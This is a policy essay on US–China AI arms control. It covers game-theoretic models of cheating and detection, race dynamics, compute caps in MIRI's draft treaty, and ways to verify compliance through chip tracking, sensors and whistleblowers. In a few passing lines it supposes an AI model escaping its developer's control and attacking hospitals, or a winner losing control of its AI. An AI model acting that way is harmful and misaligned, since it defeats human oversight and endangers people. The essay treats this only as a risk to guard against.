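A maximalist cheats whatever the chance of detection. Let p be the probability that the rival is one, and suppose that undetected cheating leaves the government with −100. If the rival is not a maximalist and would comply, signing brings 30. If it is a maximalist, signing brings 10 when inspectors catch it in time and −100 when they don't. Racing from the start brings 10. Signing is better when

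30(1 − p) + p[10d − 100(1 − d)] > 10, or p < 20 / (130 − 110d).

If detection is 50% likely, the government should sign only if the chance of facing a maximalist is below 27%. This limit rises to 48% if detection is 80% likely and to 78% if it is 95% likely. The table also shows the largest prize a calculating rival would give up at each probability of detection.

| Chance of timely detection | Largest prize a calculating rival would give up | Signing beats racing if the chance of a maximalist is below |
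|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 15% |
| 50% | 50 | 27% |
| 80% | 110 | 48% |
| 95% | 410 | 78% |
| 99% | 2,010 | 95% |

The analyst in the earlier example put the chance that the rival was a maximalist at 39% after hearing it talk of dominance. At that estimate, her government should sign only if inspectors had at least a 72% chance of catching a violation in time. Once the rival accepted inspection, her estimate fell to 14%, just low enough for her government to sign even with no chance of detection. But that satisfies only the second step, because with a prize of 100, an ordinary competitor would still cheat unless detection were at least 78% likely.

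Better verification can replace trust only up to a point, which depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is 1,000, any rival that values victory at that amount would cheat even with a 95% chance of detection, so distinguishing a maximalist from an ordinary competitor would no longer help. That weakens the result in the last column, where signing seems acceptable at this prize and level of detection even if the rival is more likely than not a maximalist. A bigger prize for the cheat probably also means a bigger loss for the victim. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the limit on p at 95% detection would fall from 78% to 28%.

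*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a similar test, in which early detection shortens the cheat's head start but doesn't stop the race. The first side to defect has about an even chance of winning that race if detection is fast, and may have a much higher chance if detection is slow. Suppose mutual compliance is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth 2, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. At even odds, cheating is worth at most 1, so it is no better than complying. If slow detection raised the chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be better than complying unless the race had more than a 44% chance of ending in a catastrophe for both sides.

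### Why punishment needs a next round

Ordinary arms control can work with much slower detection than these figures suggest, because the victim of a violation can still respond afterwards. Game theorists often model this with a grim trigger, in which each side cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. Suppose that cheating brings 5 points a period while it stays hidden, instead of a final prize, and that both sides race forever once it is discovered. A side that cheated undetected for six periods would end up with 28.7 points, less than the 30 from complying. It would gain by cheating only if it stayed undetected for at least seven periods.

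The grim trigger has no effect in a winner-takes-all race because the winner, like the survivor of Fearon's two gunslingers, has nothing more to fear from the loser. The violator expects to escape later punishment, however patient it is. Schelling's remedy of dividing a bargain into small steps also fails if one step can decide the outcome. The agreement then depends entirely on the chance of discovering a violation before the violator has won, which is why the test gives so much weight to the prize and timely detection.

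### Models of a race with one finish

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single-round race of this kind. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team, so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

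The results depend heavily on what the teams know. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A leader that knows its rival's capability has a reason to cut safety when the rival is close behind, but not when the gap is wide. Halving the enmity lowers the last two figures to 19% and 23%. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is at least 60% whatever the teams know, although Armstrong and colleagues also found cases in which extra teams made the race safer.

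The teams in the model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to one another, so information can't help them enforce anything. This makes the result a weaker argument than it seems against transparency, on which most proposals for AI agreements depend. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft for the Centre for the Governance of AI, add that the harm comes from competitors knowing exactly what they must do to outdo each other. Nobody yet knows that about the most advanced AI. Their objection seems right for information about compliance. It is weaker for information about capabilities, but inspectors can confirm that a training run stayed within a limit without revealing how close the two sides are.

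Some models rule out an agreement by assumption. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state values its own capability minus a fraction of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone loses security, and both cut safety to the minimum. These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma and leave out the possibility that a state fears an uncontrollable AI more than it fears losing the race.

### Models in which rivals can respond

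Stafford and Trager model a race between two states over many periods. Each state can fund research, which produces discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Any discovery may be "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives its owner a lasting benefit and the other state a lasting loss. The leader can also share its knowledge.

In one bargain researchers have studied, the laggard stops its research, and the leader passes on an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing. The laggard gains technology without doing the research, and the leader gains a safer race that it is sure to win.

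Whether the bargain holds depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If everyday advances in AI bring small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out or accepts a deal, which Stafford and Trager call the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. If the benefits are larger, even a distant laggard wants to keep racing, and a deal may be possible only at a moderate gap, which they call the "Goldilocks" effect. In one of their examples, both sides cooperate if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard thinks it can win and breaks the deal. If the leader is three or more ahead, it no longer fears the laggard enough to share.

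Higher stakes can help such a bargain, although they made cheating more tempting in the two-step test. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing in their example from 4 to 1, no gap allowed a bargain, because the leader had too little to fear from an open race. Unlike in the two-step test, their leader can offer the laggard something in return for giving up, and it will do so at a wider gap if it has more to fear from losing.

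Simply paying the laggard to stay out of the race often fails because the leader's advantage keeps growing. Once the laggard is too far behind to usefully resume the race, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and rejoins earlier, and the leader, foreseeing that, stops paying earlier still, until neither has a reason to start the arrangement. Sharing technology avoids this version of Powell's commitment problem by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

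The bargain can survive without perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager found that a laggard able to do secret research sometimes still preferred to comply, such as when transformative AI was probably many periods away or accidents would be very harmful. This is much less reassuring to a government that expects the decisive breakthrough soon. The laggard also has to accept that the leader will reach transformative AI first, which few governments would do if they thought losing meant subjugation.

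Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people predicted in the 1960s. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the United States intended the treaty as a trade. Stafford and Trager reply that other states would not have joined without the promise of help, though they acknowledge evidence that civilian assistance made some recipients more likely to seek weapons.

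In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can each stop development for good. Further development by either firm risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will notice and follow. If each firm learns only slowly that the other has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues, so both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

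They then let each firm suspect that the other is a type that never stops, which is close to the maximalist in the two-step test. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With middling trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. When trust is middling, faster detection can make matters worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. An agreement therefore needs a common start date as well as inspectors. The two-step test does not capture the danger of waiting because it assumes both sides begin by holding back.

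Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines whether two profit-seeking firms, which can slow down and speed up again, will hold development to the pace of safety research if nobody forces them to. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of it. In one example, safety research moves at half the top speed of development, and a firm's profits respond twice as strongly to its own progress as to its rival's. If the rate of disaster in a race is below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms can't sustain restraint. Between 0.5 and 1, they can sustain either restraint or racing. Above 1, they can sustain restraint but not constant racing, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did.

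Between those two limits, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their work, because a firm that secretly races keeps its head start even after the other responds. If the danger is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, then by the formula, restraint can survive a detection delay about three times as long when the rate of disaster is 0.9 as when it is 0.7. When the rate is above 1, restraint can survive any delay, but if work is hidden, racing is also a possible outcome, however great the danger.

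Shared danger can therefore replace some verification. This also holds in the two-step test. If the winner has an even chance of losing control of its AI and ending up with nothing, a prize of 100 is worth only 50, and the detection required falls from 78% to 50%. However, the firms in the model agree on how dangerous the race is, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. American and Chinese governments that disagreed about the danger would not restrain each other this way.

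### How long would a lead last?

The size of the prize governments expect depends mostly on whether they think a lead would last. The main argument that it would last is that AI could improve itself. Stafford and Trager take this argument seriously but note that the returns to self-improvement may fall sharply. Discoveries in AI also spread quickly across borders, although governments can slow this with export controls.

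Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner of a race would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that fear of a rival gaining one is at least as good a reason to cooperate as to race, since an agreement can also prevent the rival from gaining it. The argument for cooperation is persuasive if violations would be detected in time. Otherwise, a government that feared a decisive loss would have good reason to keep racing.

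Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that any lead could be decisive. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could not test such a complicated plan in realistic conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a state with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

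If Fearon is right, the winner could take only so much from another nuclear power. It could still gain markets and allies, and Fearon worries that AI could help people subvert whole societies. His argument also offers little reassurance to companies, which have no nuclear deterrent, or to states without nuclear weapons.

Leaders act on what they believe about AI, as Mueller points out, so Chinese leaders who expected a decisive American victory would behave as if the prize were enormous, even if Fearon was right. Persuading a rival that its nuclear deterrent will survive could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections would. In the two-step test, lowering the perceived prize from 1,000 to 100 cuts the required chance of detection from 98% to 78%.

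### Whether the leader and the laggard would sign

If leads fade quickly, both sides have reason to sign an agreement. The leader gives up an advantage it would soon have lost, and the laggard avoids an expensive race for a temporary gain. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks the United States and China might then at least agree to warn each other of large training runs. But if a large enough lead would be decisive, he expects the laggard to welcome such warnings and the leader to have no reason to take part. He writes that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

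In the illustrative payoffs, a decisive lead would change an open race from a steady 10 for each side into a gamble between winning 100 and losing 100. A leader with more than a 65% chance of winning would refuse an agreement, because it would expect more from that gamble than the 30 it gets from restraint. Its rival, with less than a 35% chance, would expect to lose more than 30 and would be eager to sign. If the race also had a 15% chance of a disaster in which each side lost 100, the leader would refuse only if its chance of winning, assuming no disaster, were above about 76%.

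*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about which side is the obstacle. In this preprint, two states each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and a moratorium. Racing gives a state an advantage over one that pauses, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states. The preprint measures that harm relative to the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1.

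The formulas give two thresholds for a race in which the two states are level, the winner takes all and the outcome is fairly predictable. Each state would join a moratorium that the other kept if it rated the harm from a disaster above about 1.6, and would pause even while the other raced if it rated the harm above about 8.9. Between those figures the two states are in an assurance game, and below 1.6 they race. If the loser kept 30% of the value of a safe victory, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a less decisive lead again makes an agreement easier.

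When one side is ahead, the leader is more cautious than the laggard. With a lead that would give it an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice, the leader would pause even if the laggard kept racing, once the harm from a disaster was above about 1.4. The laggard would keep racing after the leader paused unless that harm was above about 3.6. Between those figures, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". They think officials' fear of disaster is rising, but they rely mostly on expert statements, opinion polls and government initiatives from 2023 to 2025, which are weak evidence of how much a president would give up to avoid a disaster.

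The two conclusions differ because they concern agreements that affect the lead differently. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader that joins a moratorium keeps its 88% chance of winning later, so it gives up almost nothing by pausing. Daley considers a system of warnings that would help the laggard respond before the lead became decisive. A leader is therefore more likely to accept a limit that preserves the gap, while a laggard is more likely to accept one that lets it catch up. A government that believes it is far ahead, as Trump claims the United States is, will probably insist on a limit that preserves its lead or refuse to sign.

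## Choosing what to limit

A government that thinks an agreement could hold still has to decide what to limit. That choice affects how much a party could gain by cheating and how likely it is to be caught in time. Some limits are easy to check but have little effect, while some that would have a large effect are hard or impossible to check.

### Six possible limits

Negotiators could halt all work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task. They could cap the compute used to train any single model, or require only advance notice of large training runs. They could make developers wait a few months before letting a new model help build its successor. They could ban particular uses of AI, or just promise to warn each other of incidents.

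| Limit | What it would prevent | How visible a breach would be | Cost to the leader | Cost to the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to superintelligence work | More capable general models | High for large runs, low for small research teams | The chance to extend its lead | The chance to catch up |
| Cap on training compute | The largest new models, until methods improve | High for large data centres | Much of the value of having more chips | Catching up by spending more |
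| Advance notice of large runs | Surprise | Similar to a cap | Secrecy about its plans | Secrecy, but it gains the more useful warnings |
| Waiting period | Sudden acceleration | Low | Speed, when it has the best model | Less, since weaker models help less |
| Ban on particular uses | Only the uses named | Often none until the use occurs | Usually small | Usually small |
| Incident warnings | Mistaking an accident for an attack | Low | Embarrassment | Embarrassment |

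Incident warnings require the smallest concessions. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese hospitals, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the accident as an act of war. Washington and Beijing announced a channel for such calls in 2026. But a government that hides an incident looks the same as one that had none, and warnings don't slow the race.

Banning particular uses of AI doesn't slow the race. The United States and China have had one such rule since 2024, an understanding that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A ban on all military uses is probably infeasible because AI is so widely available, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

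Requiring developers to wait before using a new model to help train the next one would slow the race. If a developer trains a new model every six months with its latest model's help, a three-month wait would stretch the cycle to nine months, and the developer would train four models in three years instead of six. This could help with Powell's commitment problem. In the earlier example of a fast-growing lead, a wait that more than halved the leader's pace would have made a bargain possible. But a breach would be hard to detect, because it would happen on the company's own computers and look much like ordinary use of a model.

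The other three options all concern training, and whether anyone can check them depends heavily on the technology.

### Vaynman and Volpe's two tests

States have limited some military technologies, even though almost all have civilian counterparts. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), compared 24 weapons technologies on two factors to find out why. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armies and civilian industries use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets the inspectors would see.

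| | Few industries use it | Armies and industries use it widely |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

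In the 1970s the superpowers launched their civilian rockets from pads above ground and kept their missiles in silos at isolated ranges, so the two looked very different. Long-range rockets also have few uses besides launching satellites and carrying warheads, so checking limits on them puts few other secrets at risk. By contrast, a net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for catching satellites, and many industries depend on space. Closer inspection is therefore necessary but too revealing to accept, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

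Biotechnology has the same two problems. Daley points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it may contain valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. These problems help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system, though negotiations on inspections also failed over export controls and research on biological defence.

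Vaynman and Volpe also put AI in the dead zone, according to the summary in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. They propose making military AI recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols, rather than controlling AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce these standards, and companies would join to win government business and keep access to lucrative markets. This could support a ban on particular uses, but it would do little about a general model that was dangerous before any army adopted it.

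AI chips are a more promising thing to limit than AI in general, because few companies can make them and a training cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a large industrial site that uses a lot of power. Negotiators can also make inspection easier by choosing a limit that ignores purpose. To enforce a ban on all large training runs, an inspector needs to know only whether a run is large, not whether it is military. In that respect, the chips are more like enriched uranium than anthrax. But the ban would also stop useful civilian models, and inspectors might still learn secrets, since one cluster can serve both a chatbot's customers and an intelligence agency.

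The parties can also limit only what they can check. The 1963 test-ban treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, which seismologists couldn't always distinguish from earthquakes.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a halt is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty with commentary. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published it in November 2025. They expect AI built with current methods to end in catastrophe and would stop its progress for decades if necessary, while letting people keep using existing models.

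Their limits on training count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up training compute.

| Training computation | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, with approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

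DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the cap. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Many of these are already public, so Scher and colleagues would limit their further training but would not try to stop people from running them.

Members would have 120 days to move their larger groups of chips into declared, monitored facilities. The rule would cover any group with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a secret training run above the cap would be impractical. But by the same arithmetic, a cluster small enough to stay undeclared could reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks and break the limit on further training of older models.

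The United States and China would hold most of the power. They would be the first members of the executive council, and each could veto its decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every medium-sized training run, so a French company could need written permission from both governments to train a model in France.

The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, spreads training across unmonitored sites or improves AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential, so governments could track many of them through interviews and employment records. They admit a few researchers working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to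 find.

Scher and colleagues seem only partly right that the treaty would give up the American technological lead. American companies could keep running their strongest existing models, while Chinese companies could not legally train new ones to match them. The United States would lose much of the benefit of having more chips and the chance to extend its lead, but China might find the halt harder to accept.

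Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, begin with AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which is why governments are investing so heavily in it. That potential is a good reason to fear a one-sided halt, but also to want limits on a rival.

### Phases and countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues describe one possible path to the treaty and beyond in six stages. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The two countries would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems and notify each other of major training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test methods of inspection, and in the fourth the treaty's measures would take effect.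 The last two stages are solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to do this. There is some public support for it. In a later conference version, they note that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

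The two countries also could not maintain a halt alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause might last a couple of years before someone else did. Treaty members would therefore refuse to sell other countries AI chips or the machines that make them. This could work for some time because Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features.

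A post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes further incentives. Countries that joined could use the members' supervised data centres for approved purposes, while those that stayed out could face import bans on their AI services. Citizens of member states could not fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Outsiders could still improve their methods until they needed fewer chips, though the team expects this to take a country with few chips many years.

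As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a prohibited project in any country. They would promise not to treat such attacks as aggression, but a country that never signed would not be bound by this. The plan also needs China to remain a member, because China is building its own chip supply chain and would be the hardest country to cut off.

### Warning without restraint

Daley's weaker bargain resembles the second MIRI stage. The United States and China would declare every training run above an agreed size before starting it and let a joint secretariat monitor it. They could still train models of any size, so a breach would mean concealing a large run. Each side would gain some protection from surprise and have less need for expensive emergency preparations.

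Warning is worth less to the parties than mutual restraint, so they have less to lose if the agreement collapses. Suppose racing with reliable warnings is worth 15 points, while restraint is worth 30 and an open race 10, as before. If the prize for an undetected secret run were 100, a calculating rival would comply only if the chance of timely detection were at least 94%, compared with 78% under restraint. However, the prize is probably smaller if the other side never stopped training. If it were only 20, a 50% chance of detection would be enough.

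Reciprocal warning therefore suits a race with short leads, which is also when Daley expects the leader to accept it. It exposes a government to less danger than a halt does, because if the rival cheats, the government has still kept developing its own models. But Daley recognises that disclosure may become destabilising as expectations about the race change. If both sides came to believe that the next large training run could be decisive, notice of that run could give the rival a reason to attack before it finished.

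### How a compute cap loosens

Compute caps and notification thresholds use computation as a substitute for capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. The substitute gets worse over time because researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the amount needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Their data covered language models from 2012 to 2023, so the current rate could be outside that range. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that the amount was falling by a factor of about four a year, or halving every six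 months.

If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves every h months, then after t months a training run at a fixed cap can achieve what would have taken 2^(t/h) times as much computation at the start.

| Time for the requirement to halve | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 5.9 times | 20 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 181 times |
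| 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times | 4,096 times |

Training DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much compute as the MIRI cap allows, so a developer could legally train an equally capable model once the compute required had halved twice. That would take 16 months at the central estimate, or 10 to 28 months across the range.

The members would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability constant. At a threefold improvement each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, too small even to require a report under the present draft. The limit for undeclared clusters would fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. Progress can also come in jumps. The same 2024 study estimates that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor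 of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

A developer can also use more computation when running a model, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts before answering. Suppose a model trained under the cap solves a difficult programming task in 10% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and an automatic test identifies a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 90% at 22 attempts. This takes 22 times as much computation as one attempt, and none of it counts as training. The gain is smaller if the model keeps making the same mistake or the answers are hard to check.

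The MIRI draft would count the training that teaches a model to reason, but it excludes methods such as prompting that leave the model unchanged. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models were capable enough for such research to matter much. A treaty signed now could not safely rely on that judgement and would probably need to limit use of the strongest models as well.

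### Equal limits, revision and expiry

The same cap for everyone may still have unequal effects. If American training methods are twice as efficient as Chinese ones, a Chinese developer would need 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match an American model trained with 10²⁴. Negotiators could set different caps to correct this, but unequal limits are hard to defend at home. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The 1991 START treaty set equal ceilings of 6,000 nuclear warheads for the Soviet Union and the United States, which was easier because their arsenals were already similar in size.

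Revision clauses matter more when a limit loosens by itself. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would last only 30 days without the executive council's approval. The United States or China could therefore block a lower cap and benefit as the old one loosened. The members would hold a full review only every three years. In that time, the cap would loosen 23-fold at the central estimate if research continued at its usual pace.

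An automatic reduction would remove the advantage of blocking a revision. For example, the cap could fall by a factor of three each year unless both governments agreed to stop it. If methods improved 5.3-fold a year, the cap would still loosen in effect, but only by a factor of 1.8. If they improved 1.8-fold, it would tighten by a factor of about 1.7, and developers would complain with some justification.

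An expiry date makes cheating more tempting as the end approaches. With a prize of 100, the chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating rises from 78% to 91% when five periods are left before both sides return to racing, and to 98% in the last period. Governments may still refuse to accept permanent limits on a technology they barely understand. One compromise is to renew the agreement well before it expires, so that several years always remain.

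The MIRI draft has no expiry date, but a member could leave with 12 months' notice. The member would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, a condition for which Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent. A government leaving in order to race would have little reason to meet this condition.

### Entering in stages

The parties can begin without a treaty. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that non-binding agreements and even informal cooperation have sometimes worked, and that long-standing practice can become customary law. Washington and Beijing could start by warning each other of incidents and giving notice of large training runs, then add limits as their inspectors gain experience.

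Scher and colleagues also consider stages within the treaty. Members might declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalent chips in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would match the inspectors' growing capacity, but it would give a cheat more time to hide smaller clusters. Slow entry is also dangerous if developers keep training larger models in the meantime, because a limit on training cannot contain an existing model that can do serious harm simply by running.

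## Verifying compliance without giving away secrets

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that each will declare its large data centres and training runs. One of them decides to cheat and spends $3 billion on 100,000 Nvidia H100s, at about $30,000 each. Running at about 40% of their maximum speed, which is typical of large training runs, these chips could do about three times the permitted computation in three months. Inspectors have to discover this in time to stop it, but even a government that is keeping to the limit may have good reasons to keep them out.

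### Two claims and four ways to cheat

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the inspectors' task into checking that declared chips do only what their owners report, within the rules, and checking that no large-scale computing goes undeclared.

A developer can cheat on a declared training run by lying about what the run did, or by describing it truthfully and hoping nobody notices that it broke a rule. It can also run a secret job on declared chips or build a secret data centre.

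A calculating cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 90% of false reports, overlooked breaches and secret jobs on declared chips, but only 40% of secret data centres, their chance of catching the cheat is about 40%. The cheat could also split the work evenly between declared chips and a hidden site, so that each half is too small to attract attention. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit to prevent this.

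They describe six layers of verification that could each check both claims. Three rely on hardware and three on people.

### Watching the declared chips

Chip designers can build verification into AI chips. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then keep a signed record of the code and data used to train a model. Confidential computing could let inspectors test a model inside protected hardware without seeing the model or revealing their test questions. Designers could also make chips that stop working unless inspectors renew their licences, which would soon make a secret data centre useless.

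Security features built into the chips give the most direct view of the computation, but a developer that wants to cheat owns the chips and may have designed them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

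Inspectors could instead attach their own network taps to record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Analysts would then compare the sample with the declared work. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that links the chips. Inspectors would also need either unencrypted data or the decryption key.

In the remaining hardware layer, sensors measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions so that inspectors can estimate how much work the chips did. Inspectors also rerun random pieces of the declared training on computers that both sides trust, to check that the results roughly match. If the declared work accounts for only 70% of what the chips appear to have done, the owner has to explain the other 30%. Power readings alone still leave room for a great deal of hidden work, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*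 (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in tests on an older Nvidia chip that combining them with other checks can considerably reduce the amount that could be hidden.

A cruder method is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. Chips training a large model must exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests giving groups of perhaps 128 chips fast connections to each other but very slow connections to everything else. The chips could still serve a chatbot's customers but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

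### Finding chips that nobody declared

Taps and sensors can't help with a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that finding hidden computing is the part of verification most likely to fail first as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Satellites can reliably find data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment, if they use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The cheat's 100,000 chips would need about 100 megawatts on one site, but if they were spread evenly over 20 sites, each would use only about 5 megawatts, which is below that threshold.

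Training across many sites is harder than training in one place, but inspectors can't rely on that difficulty for long. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes that developers will be able to spread training across sites with little loss of efficiency.

Public records leave many AI chips unaccounted for, so a developer could hide some. The research organisation Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, although knowing the owner doesn't always reveal the location. The cheating developer needs only about 2% of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI hasn't traced to an owner.

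Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors would record each chip when it was made, then spot-check chips until their owners destroyed them. Tracking is easier because so few companies can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the tracking worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. They do not think anyone could build a secret factory for the most advanced chips today, but a secret factory would become easier to build if less advanced chips were enough.

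### Relying on people

Many people work on a big training run and might reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Suppose each person who knows about the secret run has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in time. The chance that at least one of them does so is 94% with 287 people, 40% with 50, and 10% with 10. A state would keep the team small and vet it carefully, and the vetting may lower the chance even for a team of the same size. If AI systems did more of the engineering, fewer people would need to know.

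Inspectors could run a whistleblower programme that offers rewards and anonymity. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly meet staff in person, so that a government could not easily prevent someone from reporting a violation. External auditors working inside the companies could also notice violations.

Interviews are useful because people who are hiding something may contradict each other. Scher and colleagues, in their draft treaty to halt superintelligence, would use interviews mainly to spot-check what governments report. They note that a data centre also depends on hardware sellers and air-conditioning technicians, whom a government may vet less carefully than its researchers. They would also use sting operations against chip smugglers, but do not expect these to catch a state.

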